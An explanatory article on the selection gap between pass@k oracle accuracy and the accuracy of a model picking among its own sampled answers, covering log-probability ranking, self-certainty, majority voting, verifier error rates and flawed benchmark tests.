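# How far a language model's own choice among its answers falls short of a perfect choice, and what this says about self-evaluation

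## What is compared when a model's choice is set against an oracle's?

A language model's selection gap is the difference between two scores on the same set of questions. The model writes a batch of answers to each question. The higher score counts a question as solved if any answer in the batch is correct. The lower score counts it as solved only if the single answer picked by the model, or by some other rule, is correct. The gap is often large because a model may write a correct answer among many tries and still fail to identify it. Researchers at OpenAI measured such a gap in 2021 on Codex, an early model for writing programs, and later work has used the same comparison to study how well models evaluate their own answers.

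Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, points out that a study may credit a system for one success in 100 tries, while the system's users receive one answer. They don't benefit from that success unless something can find the correct answer among the 100.

### Sampling, selectors and oracles

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one to add to the text. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 94% and 6%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 67% and 33%. Many experiments also use a cut-off called top-p, usually set to 0.95, which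 restricts the draw to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability.

Because each step of generation is a random draw, a model can give different answers to the same question. The candidate pool is the set of answers sampled from a model for one question, and how varied it is depends a good deal on temperature. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested a Codex model with 679 million parameters. A temperature of 0.2 gave the best results for a single sample, while 0.8 gave the best chance of at least one success in 100 samples. The higher temperature helps with 100 samples because it makes the pool more varied, and only one answer has to be correct. Any figure for the selection gap is therefore specific to the temperature and pool size used.

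A selector is any rule that picks one answer from the pool without seeing the ground truth. It might pick the answer with the highest mean log-probability (the average, over the answer's tokens, of the logarithm of the probability the model gave each one), the most common final answer, or the answer scored highest by a verifier, which is a model or program that scores answers for correctness. Selection is self-evaluation when the model that wrote the answers also scores them or chooses among them. The success of a separately trained verifier is not evidence that the model can judge its own answers.

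The oracle is a chooser that knows which answers are correct. In experiments, a source of ground truth serves as the oracle. For programs, this is usually a set of unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. HumanEval, the benchmark on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex, has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. For mathematics and science questions, it is usually an answer key. For formal mathematics, it can be a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step of a proof mechanically. Lean is unusual because a system in real use can consult it too, whereas someone who needs an answer to a new physics question has no answer key.

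### The quantities

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with a pool of ten answers for each question. Overall, 40% of the answers are correct. At least one answer is correct in 80 of the pools, and a selector picks a correct answer for 50 of the questions.

| Quantity | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sample accuracy (pass@1) | share of questions that one random sample answers correctly | 40% |
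| Selected accuracy | share of questions for which the selector's pick is correct | 50% |
| Oracle accuracy (pass@k) | share of questions with at least one correct answer among k samples | 80% |
| Headroom | oracle accuracy minus single-sample accuracy | 40 points |
| Selection gain | selected accuracy minus single-sample accuracy | 10 points |
| Selection gap | oracle accuracy minus selected accuracy | 30 points |
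| Recovered share | selection gain divided by headroom | 25% |

Gain and gap add up to the headroom. A selector that picks at random has a gain of zero on average, and one that picks wrong answers more often than chance has a negative gain and a negative recovered share.

Emadi also uses conditional selection accuracy, the chance that the selector picks a correct answer when the pool contains one. Here that is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. A random pick would get 40 out of 80, so the recovered share of 25% better shows what the selector contributes. Emadi's measure is useful for weighing more samples against better selection. In one invented example, each answer has a 20% chance of being correct, and a fixed budget covers either ten answers and a weaker selector or six answers and a better selector that uses more of the budget. The ten answers include a correct one 89% of the time, and the weaker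 selector finds it in 65% of those cases, for a selected accuracy of 58%. The six answers include a correct one only 74% of the time, but the better selector finds it in 95% of those cases, so this system reaches a higher selected accuracy, 70%, despite its lower oracle accuracy.

### Estimating oracle accuracy

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k answers per question and see whether any is correct. That yields a bare yes or no for each question, and the result swings from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n of answers (200 in their case, for k up to 100), counted the c correct ones, and computed the chance that k answers taken at random from the n would include at least one of them:

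pass@k = average over questions of [ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k) ]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With ten answers, two of them correct, and k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to take five answers and C(8, 5) = 56 ways to take five wrong ones. The chance that all five are wrong is therefore 56/252, or 0.222, so pass@5 is 0.778. Calculating the chance that both correct answers are among the five not taken gives the same result, 5/10 × 4/9 = 0.222.

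Using the observed success rate to estimate the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds gives a result that is too low on average. If two of ten answers are correct, the observed rate is 0.2 and the estimate is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.672. This is equivalent to drawing five answers from the ten with replacement, so the same wrong answer can come up twice. Chen and colleagues found that the shortfall does not fully disappear even when the number of sampled answers, n, is more than five times the number of tries, k.

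Their own formula is right on average. Let p be the true chance that one sample is correct. The count c then follows a binomial distribution, taking each value i with probability C(n, i) pⁱ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. When this is multiplied by the miss rate C(n−i, k)/C(n, k), the three binomial coefficients simplify to C(n−k, i). Taking out a factor of (1−p)ᵏ leaves the binomial probabilities for n−k trials, which sum to 1. The average miss rate is therefore (1−p)ᵏ, the chance that k fresh samples all fail.

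*Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on agents that write code, says the formula requires that the samples be independent draws from the model on the same prompt, and that n should be reasonably large relative to k. The second condition is there to limit noise, since the estimate is unbiased whenever n is at least k. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) uses the estimator with only eight samples per question and k up to 8. At k = 8, the formula returns 1 if any sample is correct and 0 otherwise, which is the same yes-or-no result it was meant to replace.

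### Two opposite meanings of one term

Papers differ on whether a large "generation-verification gap" is good or bad. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of models that train on their own filtered output, uses the term for the improvement that verification brings, so a large gap is good. J(f) is the expected score of a model f, which for right-or-wrong questions is its single-sample accuracy. A verifier g scores the model's answers, and those scores are used to reweight them, for instance by discarding every answer below a threshold. The gap is the expected score after reweighting minus J(f). It is a selection gain, except that it averages over all the answers that survive the filter, while a selector would return one.

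Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, first released in June 2025, define the same phrase as pass@K minus the selector's success rate. This is the selection gap, and a large one means the selector often fails to pick a correct answer when one is available. They aim to shrink it by combining many imperfect verifiers.

In the running example, the first definition (the gain) gives 10 points and the second (the gap) gives 30. If the selector improves until it is right on 60 questions, the gain rises to 20 and the gap falls to 20. But both can also rise. If a bigger pool lifts oracle accuracy from 80% to 90% while selected accuracy rises only from 50% to 52%, the gain grows to 12 points and the gap to 38. The same experiment would then count as progress under the first definition and a setback under the second.

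Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which is easy to confuse with the recovered share. It is the improvement on each question divided by the distance to a perfect score, averaged over questions. They use it because a model already at 99% can gain at most one point, however good the verifier is. If 40% of answers to a question are correct before filtering and 50% after, the relative gap for that question is 10/60, or about 17%. The recovered share instead divides by the distance to pass@k, the score a perfect chooser could reach with the same pool of answers.

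### Where the oracle misleads

All of this treats the oracle as infallible. A proof checker comes closer to that than tests or answer keys do, but it guarantees only the formal statement, and someone still has to check that it matches the original question.

Unit tests can pass wrong programs. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, studied this in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and change requests from open-source software. In one task, the correct fix converts a database password to a string before passing it on. The original test uses only passwords that are already strings, so 25 patches that leave out the conversion pass it. Yu and colleagues used a language model to write more tests, aimed at code the old tests never ran and at plausible but wrong patches made for the purpose. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, or 19.78%, and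 the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Stricter tests can also reject correct programs, so Yu and colleagues loosened those tied too closely to the reference fix. The exact figure depends on how well that step worked. Other benchmarks seem much more reliable. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) puts the rate of wrong programs at 4 in 216 among passing repairs that differed from the reference, and quotes a rate of 6.5% for a sample of 101 programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems.

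Even if tests rarely pass wrong programs, the errors matter when the pool is large. If a model never solves a problem and the tests pass 2% of its wrong programs, the chance that at least one of 100 independent samples passes is 87%. Oracle accuracy will therefore very likely count the problem as solved, while a selector that correctly rejects the wrong program that passed gets no credit.

Tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from the same benchmark that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. The rate for the whole benchmark is presumably lower, since the audit covered only problems that o3 struggled with. One test imports a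 function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. If every program in a pool uses another name, the oracle gets no credit for the problem, and the gap looks smaller than it is. If one program happens to use that name, the oracle gets credit but a selector that prefers an equally good program does not, and the gap looks larger than it is.

An oracle that uses the answer key gets credit for lucky guesses. Ten random guesses at a four-option question include the right option with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. A model that guessed at random would therefore have a single-sample accuracy of 25%, an oracle accuracy of 94% and a headroom of 69 points. No selector could recover any of that headroom without another source of knowledge about the answer, so it would not show a failure of self-evaluation.

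Numerical answers can have the same problem. In *Beyond Pass@k* (not the later paper on code agents), Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested a small Qwen model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 samples per problem, the model reached an oracle accuracy of 100%, but blind guessing among 30 values would reach 97% after 100 tries. They propose reporting Cover@τ, the share of questions that a model gets right in at least a fraction τ of its samples, and they prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ with weights k(1−τ)ᵏ⁻¹. The weights are equal at k = 1, but at k = 100 they are centred on a τ of about 1%, so pass@100 mostly measures whether a model is ever right. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32 for much the same reason.

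An answer key can also be wrong. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and found 16 with a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. On such a question, a selector that picks the correct answer gets no credit, and the oracle gets credit only if some answer in the pool matches the incorrect key.

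The harder cases are correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read a Qwen mathematics model's solutions to problems from AIME, an American school competition. A separate reward model selected the answers, so this did not test self-evaluation. The gap between the oracle and the selector was substantial when only final answers counted. It was noticeably smaller when solutions with flawed reasoning were excluded, because the oracle's score had included more of these than the selector's. Part of the apparent selection gap therefore came from answers that a careful judge would have been right to reject. However, the readers applied a strict standard, counting a missing essential step as a flaw, and none of the models were the newer kind that reason at length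 before answering.

Newer models still give correct answers with faulty reasoning, though how often is hard to say. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports rates from 13.8% of correct answers for GPT-5 to 48% for o4-mini, but it used 32 questions chosen because another model had already shown the fault on them. Yeadon and colleagues did not select questions this way, and found errors in the reasoning behind 24 of 154 correct physics answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They counted any false step, even if the conclusion did not depend on it.

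## How large is the gap when a model ranks answers by its own probabilities?

A model can choose among its answers by reusing the probabilities it computed while writing them. This takes little computation, because nobody has to train a judge or run the model again. Chen and colleagues tried it with Codex because a programmer using an autocomplete tool wants a single suggestion, and the tool has no unit tests to help it choose one.

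### The Codex experiment

Chen and colleagues sampled 100 programs for each of the 164 HumanEval problems from Codex-S, a 12-billion-parameter version of Codex that they had trained further on correct, self-contained functions. A single sample solved 37.7% of the problems, the program with the highest mean log-probability solved 44.5%, and an oracle that used the unit tests to choose solved 77.5%. The selection gap is 33.0 points. Choosing by mean log-probability gained 6.8 points over a single sample, out of a headroom of 39.8, so the recovered share is 17%. When at least one of the 100 programs was correct, this method still picked a wrong one about 43% of the time.

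The 17% is probably too low. The caption to the chart with these figures gives a temperature of 0.8 for every sample, but according to the text, Chen and colleagues measured single-sample accuracy at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token. They also report a single-sample accuracy of 32.2% for Codex-S at 0.8. With that baseline, the gain is 12.3 points and the recovered share is 27%. This fits better with their finding that ranking by mean log-probability beat random ranking by 11.6 points on average. The gap stays at 33.0 points because it doesn't depend on the baseline. However, the text gives a temperature of 1 for the oracle score, so the two scores behind the gap may come from different pools of samples.

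Chen and colleagues also tried two other selectors, this time on the original 12-billion-parameter Codex. One was the summed log-probability, which ranks programs by the probability of the whole text, without dividing by the number of tokens. It could do slightly worse than a random pick. The other, back-translation, used Codex-D, a model they had trained to write descriptions of code, and picked the program from which Codex-D would be most likely to produce the original problem description. This beat a random pick but not the mean log-probability, and they noted that it seemed to overfit quickly. Codex-D was a weak basis for judging programs, since people who graded its descriptions by hand accepted only 20.3% of them. Back-translation also isn't pure self-evaluation, because Codex-D was trained separately.

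### Reranking in translation and code

Choosing among a system's candidate outputs, or reranking, is older than Codex. Farinhas, Li and Martins (2024), in *Reranking Laws for Language Generation*, cite work from 2002 on minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate that agrees best on average with the others. They also compare rerankers with an oracle, or perfect reranker. In one experiment, on machine translation, they sampled 50 translations of each sentence in a set of English medical sentences. The oracle picked the translation that scored highest on COMET-22, an automatic quality metric, and any translation scoring below 0.85 counted as unacceptable. Minimum Bayes risk decoding failed less often than a reranker based on CometKiwi, a metric that needs no reference translation. But it had an advantage because it measured agreement between candidates with COMET-22, the same metric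 used to define failure. Both rerankers relied on outside models, so the experiment measures a selection gap but doesn't test self-evaluation.

Jain, Deoras and colleagues (2023) tested mean log-probability more widely, on code, in *Lightweight reranking for language model generations*. They sampled 125 programs per problem from each of five models and repeatedly drew pools of 25 from them. Across three sets of Python problems, two of which overlap, picking by mean log-probability beat a random pick in 14 of 15 comparisons, by about 1 to 10 points. The largest gain and the only loss came from the same model, Codex-davinci-002. Picking by mean log-probability raised its score from 43.5% to 53.9% on HumanEval but lowered it from 53.6% to 51.2% on MBPP, another collection of short programming problems. So a gain on one benchmark is weak evidence that the method will help on another, even with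 the same model and programming language.

### The reversal on competition mathematics

Codex wrote short programs without reasoning first. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, tested the same scores on models that reason at length before they answer. They took 120 questions from four mathematics competitions and had 20 model configurations answer each one 80 times, at a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. They then ran several selectors on the same random subsets of the stored answers, so that no selector could do better just by receiving better answers.

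The table gives their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, a 2025 open model with the highest single-sample accuracy of the 20, at 75.56%. The gaps and recovered shares are calculated from their figures.

| Selector | Accuracy, 8 answers | Accuracy, 80 answers | Gap, 80 answers | Recovered share, 80 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean log-probability | 74.56% | 65.83% | 25.8 points | −60% |
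| Highest summed log-probability | 78.45% | 77.50% | 14.2 points | 12% |
| Most common final answer | 77.74% | 78.33% | 13.3 points | 17% |
| Oracle | 85.83% | 91.67% | 0 | 100% |

With 80 answers per question, choosing the one with the highest mean log-probability gave a correct answer to 79 of the 120 questions. A random choice would have been right on about 91, and 110 questions had at least one correct answer among the 80. Choosing by summed log-probability was right on 93 and choosing the most common answer on 94, a difference too small to be meaningful.

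The results are quite uncertain because the test has only 120 questions. Hariri and colleagues give a 95% interval of 68.8% to 82.2% for the model's single-sample accuracy. The 14-question difference between the two log-probability scores is less uncertain, because both were used to choose from the same answers to the same questions, but it comes from one model. Hariri and colleagues also tested a verifier that was given the reference answer, and it reached 89.17%. It is not a true selector, but its result shows how much of the possible improvement a well-informed judge could achieve with these pools of answers.

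Ranking answers by summed log-probability gives a small gain over a random pick here, while ranking by the mean does much worse than random. This reverses the Codex result, where the mean beat a random pick and the sum could do slightly worse than one.

### Why probability and correctness come apart

The most likely reason for the reversal is length. A token's probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most zero, and an extra token can never raise the sum. The sum therefore favors short answers, which among programs of a few lines may be ones that stop too early or leave out a special case. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens removes this penalty on length.

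Differences in length are far larger with long reasoning. Suppose one solution takes 10,000 tokens with a mean log-probability of −0.30, and another takes 30,000 tokens with a mean of −0.25. The longer solution has the higher mean but the lower sum, −7,500 compared with −3,000. It would need a mean above −0.10 to win on the sum. Ranking by the sum therefore comes close to picking the shortest answer. That could work quite well if a model finishes quickly when it has found a good approach and keeps going when it hasn't. Ranking by the mean could then do badly, because a long, unsuccessful attempt may contain many repeated phrases that are easy to predict. Hariri and colleagues note that the two scores favor different lengths, but they don't test whether length accounts for the reversal.

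Results from a different model give this explanation some support. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, sampled 64 responses per mathematics question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They ranked the responses by perplexity, which gives the same order as mean log-probability, and found a bias towards longer responses. The ranking also favored responses that contained no answer, often because the model had started repeating itself or stopped early.

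Even without any length bias, the probability of a text is different from the probability of the answer it contains. The second is a sum over every text that reaches that answer:

P(answer a) = sum of P(text y) over all texts y that end in a

Suppose a model can write the correct answer in 50 ways, each with a probability of 1%, and a wrong answer in one way, with a probability of 4%. The model gives the correct answer half the time, yet its most probable text is wrong. Picking the most common final answer among many samples avoids this problem, because an answer's share of the samples estimates its total probability across all the ways of writing it. The benefit of voting levels off as the number of samples grows.

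Programs have no short final answer to count, so Jain and colleagues measured partial agreement instead. In their example, the task is to delete from one string every character that appears in another. The first program deletes the characters but returns a list, the second returns a string but deletes nothing, and the third correctly deletes the characters and returns a string. The third program shares one property with each of the others, and those two share none, so the third has the highest total agreement even though no other program fully matches it.

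In practice nobody knows in advance which properties matter, so Jain and colleagues approximated agreement by counting the distinct tokens that two programs share. For Codex-davinci-002 on HumanEval, ranking programs by this count scored 53.9%, the same as ranking them by mean log-probability, although the count uses no probabilities. Combining the two scored 56.8%.

A model can assign high probability to a wrong answer. If it has learned a wrong formula, for example, it may write that formula almost every time it needs it. Correcting for length or pooling different wordings won't help then, because the wrong answer is also the most common one.

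A confidence score can also reflect how hard a question is without helping to choose among its answers. Kang and colleagues found that their own confidence score fell on average as mathematics problems got harder, for both correct and incorrect responses. The score therefore partly measures the difficulty of the question, which is the same for every answer in the pool. A model could give 90% confidence to all its answers to easy questions and 30% to all its answers to hard ones, and be right 90% and 30% of the time. Its confidence would be perfectly calibrated, meaning that it matches the actual success rates, but a selector using it could only pick at random among the answers to each question. Hariri and colleagues also warn that good calibration across questions need not make a score useful for choosing among answers to the same question.

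*Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) points out that confidence scores usually cover the written reasoning as well as the final answer, but earlier studies found that models sometimes reach a correct answer without following the steps they wrote down. How much a model relies on those steps varies widely between models and tasks. When it relies on them only a little, the probabilities of the steps are weak evidence about the answer, and a fluent explanation can earn a high score whether or not the answer is correct.

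### Self-certainty

Mean log-probability uses only the probability of the token that the model happened to draw at each step. Kang and colleagues proposed a score called self-certainty, which uses the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have drawn:

self-certainty = −(1 / nV) × Σᵢ Σⱼ log( V · pᵢ(j) )

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and pᵢ(j) is the probability that the model gives to token j at step i. The inner sum runs over the vocabulary and the outer one over the steps of the answer. At each step, the formula uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to compute how far the model's distribution is from a uniform one, in which every token is equally likely.

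With a vocabulary of four tokens, the score for a step is 0 if each token has a probability of 25%. Probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.43, and 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 2.08. Probabilities of 50%, 48%, 1% and 1% give 1.27, so this near tie between two tokens scores higher than the clear favorite at 70%. The score depends heavily on how low the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are, and less on whether one of the likely tokens is well ahead of the others.

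Kang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the score. They prove that when a small training step raises one token's probability, self-certainty at that position rises if and only if that probability was already greater than the sum of the squares of all the tokens' probabilities. With probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the threshold is 52%, so training on the most probable token raises self-certainty and training on any other token lowers it. They conclude that ordinary training, which makes desired tokens more probable, also tends to increase self-certainty. But the proof also applies when the most probable token is wrong, so evidence that self-certainty indicates correctness has to come from experiments.

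Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a temperature of 0.6. They excluded responses from which they could not extract an answer, and their baseline was the first response with a usable answer. These are the results on MATH, a benchmark of competition-style problems:

| Selector | Accuracy, 8 responses | Accuracy, 64 responses |
|---|---|---|
| First usable answer | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| Highest mean log-probability | 53.3% | 52.0% |
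| Highest self-certainty | 54.6% | 56.7% |
| Most common answer | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| Borda vote | 59.0% | 64.1% |
| Answer with highest average self-certainty | 46.9% | 32.9% |

Self-certainty improved with the larger pool, while mean log-probability got slightly worse. Kang and colleagues found no clear length bias in self-certainty, which may partly explain the difference. Still, choosing the most common final answer beat self-certainty by 6.7 points with 64 responses.

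The last row of the table comes from grouping the responses by final answer and picking the group with the highest average self-certainty. With 64 responses, this did far worse than taking the first usable answer. This is likely because an answer that appears only once is judged on a single score, which may be unusually high, while the average for a common answer stays near the middle. A larger pool contains more one-off answers, so one of them is more likely to have the highest average.

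The Borda vote avoids this by combining confidence with frequency. It ranks the N responses by self-certainty, gives the response in place r a weight of (N − r + 1)ᵖ, and adds up the weights for each final answer. Suppose four responses, ordered from most to least certain, give the answers A, B, B and C. With p = 1 their weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, so B wins by 5 to 4. With p = 2 the weights are 16, 9, 4 and 1, so A wins by 16 to 13. Setting p to 0 gives an ordinary vote, and a very large p selects the answer from the single most certain response.

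The table uses the values Kang and colleagues suggest, p = 0.3 for pools of up to 16 responses and p = 1.2 for pools of 32 or more. The Borda vote beat an ordinary vote by 0.4 points with 8 responses and 0.7 points with 64. They based this rule for p partly on their results on MATH itself, so even these small advantages may be slightly overstated. Most of the improvement over a single answer comes from counting answers, and confidence adds little.

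The methods ranked in the same order for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to reason at length. In a single run on MATH problems of medium difficulty with 64 responses, choosing by self-certainty raised accuracy from 81.4% to 84.1%. An ordinary vote reached 87.6%, and a Borda vote with p = 1.2 reached 88.1%.

Self-certainty is more useful where voting is impossible. On LiveCodeBench's programming problems, where sampled programs tend to differ from one another, it did better than always taking the most likely token, both for the Llama model and for the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. But Kang and colleagues also compared their methods with an oracle on five benchmarks, using the Llama model, and the oracle did much better than both self-certainty and the Borda vote.

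### Newer confidence scores

More recent methods track how confidence changes through an answer. A single average can hide a short passage of very low confidence, and in mathematics one bad step may ruin a solution.

DeepConf takes the few most likely tokens at each step and averages their log-probabilities, with the sign reversed. The result is high when one token dominates, because the others then have very low probabilities. This is much like self-certainty, but restricted to the top of the distribution. Hariri and colleagues describe one version that generates all the answers, then discards those with low confidence. They describe another that saves computation by stopping an answer early when its confidence over a sliding window of tokens falls below a threshold, which is set using a first batch of complete answers.

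*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) introduces NeuralConf, which scores an answer from the whole sequence of these token confidences. The scorer has no access to the question, the written reasoning, the final answer or the model's internal activations, so it can use only how confidence rises and falls. Success would show that the model's probabilities contain usable information about correctness, though a separate scorer is needed to extract it.

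These scores can't be tested on the 120 questions where mean log-probability did so badly, because Hariri and colleagues recorded the probability and rank of each token the model drew but not the probabilities of the alternatives. For a newer set of 186 competition problems, they recorded up to 20 alternatives at each step. That is enough to test a score based on the top few tokens, but not self-certainty, which needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

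## Why does the gap widen as more answers are sampled?

Sampling more answers can only help the oracle, which needs just one correct answer, but it doesn't always help a selector, which also has more wrong answers to pick from. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured both effects by sampling up to 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 MATH problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, oracle accuracy rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The paper also tested voting and reward models (models trained to score answers) as selectors, and the one that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%. Its selection gap grew from about 42 points to 57.

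Oracle accuracy keeps rising for so long because some questions are much harder than others. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) models this by letting the success rate vary from question to question. In one simple case, the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the share of questions with no correct answer among n samples is 1/(n + 1), which is 9% after 10 samples and 1% after 100. If every question had a success rate of 50%, the share would be only 0.1% after 10 samples.

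In the evenly spread case, the oracle gains about 8 points between 10 and 100 samples, and about 90% of that gain comes from questions the model gets right less than 20% of the time. So the late gains come mostly from questions with few correct answers in the pool, where most selectors do badly.

### Voting settles on the most common answer

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time. The other 20% of its answers are all different from one another.

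| Answers sampled | Oracle is right | Vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 24% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 1% |

As more answers are sampled, each answer's share of the sample approaches the probability that the model gives that answer, so the vote settles on the most probable one. Bay and Yearick conclude that voting accuracy on a whole benchmark therefore approaches the share of questions whose most probable answer is correct. More samples make the vote better on some questions and worse on others, and average accuracy often levels off.

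They checked this on 256 stored answers to each of 500 MATH problems from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. Single-sample accuracy was about 27%. Voting reached 45% with around 64 answers and barely improved with more, while the oracle reached 88%. They also used answers released by Brown and colleagues from the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. There, voting raised accuracy from 77% to 87%, and the oracle reached 100% with 10,000 samples.

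A correct answer can win the vote without a majority, as long as it gets more votes than any other answer. The small model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the MATH problems, so more than half of the problems that voting solved were ones the model usually got wrong. Voting worked on those problems because the wrong votes were spread across different answers.

Weighting votes by a reward model's scores can raise the limit. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that accuracy still converges to a fixed limit, which now depends on the reward model as well. The limit is higher than for plain voting if the reward model gives correct solutions higher scores on average. Even then, a wrong answer can win on a particular question. In the example above, average scores of 0.7 for the correct answer and 0.5 for the common wrong one give weighted totals of 0.21 and 0.25, so the wrong answer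 wins. The correct answer would win only if its average score were more than five-thirds of the wrong answer's.

The gap between voting and the oracle is considerably smaller for newer models and moderate pools. In *Funnel of Thoughts*, Park, Han and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 answers per question from six open reasoning models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. On two years of AIME problems, average single-sample accuracy was 60.7%, voting reached 75.0% and the oracle reached 83.1%, so voting achieved 64% of the oracle's gain over a single sample. On two easier sets of problems, the figures were 93.8%, 96.5% and 99.1%. These gaps of 8.1 and 2.6 points would probably widen with more than 32 samples.

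### False acceptances outnumber rare correct answers

A verifier that accepts or rejects each answer separately can choose an answer that isn't the most common, so in principle it could find the one correct answer in a thousand. But it also accepts some wrong answers, and when nearly all the answers are wrong, even a low error rate lets many through.

Suppose a verifier correctly judges 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones, and 1% of a model's answers to a question are correct. Out of 1,000 answers, 10 are correct, and the verifier accepts 9 of them. It also accepts 99 of the 990 wrong ones, so 9 of the 108 accepted answers, or 8%, are correct. If the selector picks an accepted answer at random, a bigger pool won't raise its accuracy above 8%, because the proportion of accepted answers that are correct stays the same. The oracle's accuracy, however, rises from 63% with 100 samples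 to 99% with 500.

On an easier question, where half the answers are correct, 90% of those the same verifier accepts are correct. The verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the rate at which it accepts correct answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, here 0.9/0.1 = 9. Odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 1 to 11. In the 1% case, the verifier would have to reject about 99% of wrong answers, while still accepting 90% of correct ones, for half of the accepted answers to be correct.

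Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested this by making a good verifier less accurate. Hou sampled 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions from a 1-billion-parameter model, graded them against the answer key, and then flipped a share of the verdicts at random. The recovered shares below are calculated from Hou's figures.

| Selector | Selected accuracy, 32 answers | Recovered share |
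|---|---|---|
| Grader with no verdicts flipped (oracle) | 77.2% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% | 57% |
| Most common answer | 45.5% | 44% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% | 14% |
| Check of the answer's format only | 21.3% | 1% |
| 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% | 0% |
| Single sample | 20.9% | 0% |

A verifier with a 10% error rate lost over 40% of the possible gain, and one with a 30% error rate did much worse than a simple vote. If the model had the same 20.9% success rate on every question, the odds calculation would predict that the verifier with 10% of its verdicts flipped picks a correct answer about 70% of the time. The real figure is lower because the questions differ in difficulty. On 23% of them no answer was correct, and on others few of the accepted answers were correct. Hou found that the same flipped verdicts did much less damage when used as a training signal.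 The verdicts came from the answer key, so this was not a test of self-evaluation, but the same calculation would apply to a model judging its own answers.

Random flips are in one way milder than the errors of a real verifier, which tends to repeat the same mistakes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied a system that keeps writing programs until one passes a set of unit tests. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the verifier and much larger sets of tests as the ground truth. The original tests might not include an empty list, for example, so a program that fails only on empty lists would pass every time.

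Weaker models produced such false positives more often. For some of them, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single program from GPT-4o, so they could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy however many programs they sampled.

Stroebl and colleagues also worked out how many attempts are worth making. Their mathematical model splits tasks into easy and hard ones, with values based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval:

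- 58% of tasks are easy, and the language model solves these 87% of the time.
- The other 42% are hard, and it solves these 13% of the time.
- The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones.

The first attempt has a 56% chance of producing a correct program that passes the tests and an 11% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. If the tests reject that program, there is an 83% chance that the task is hard. The chances on the second attempt are then 26% for a correct program that passes and 19% for a wrong one. By the third attempt they are 15% and 21%, so an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than correct. If returning a wrong program does as much harm as returning a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two rejected attempts and return nothing.

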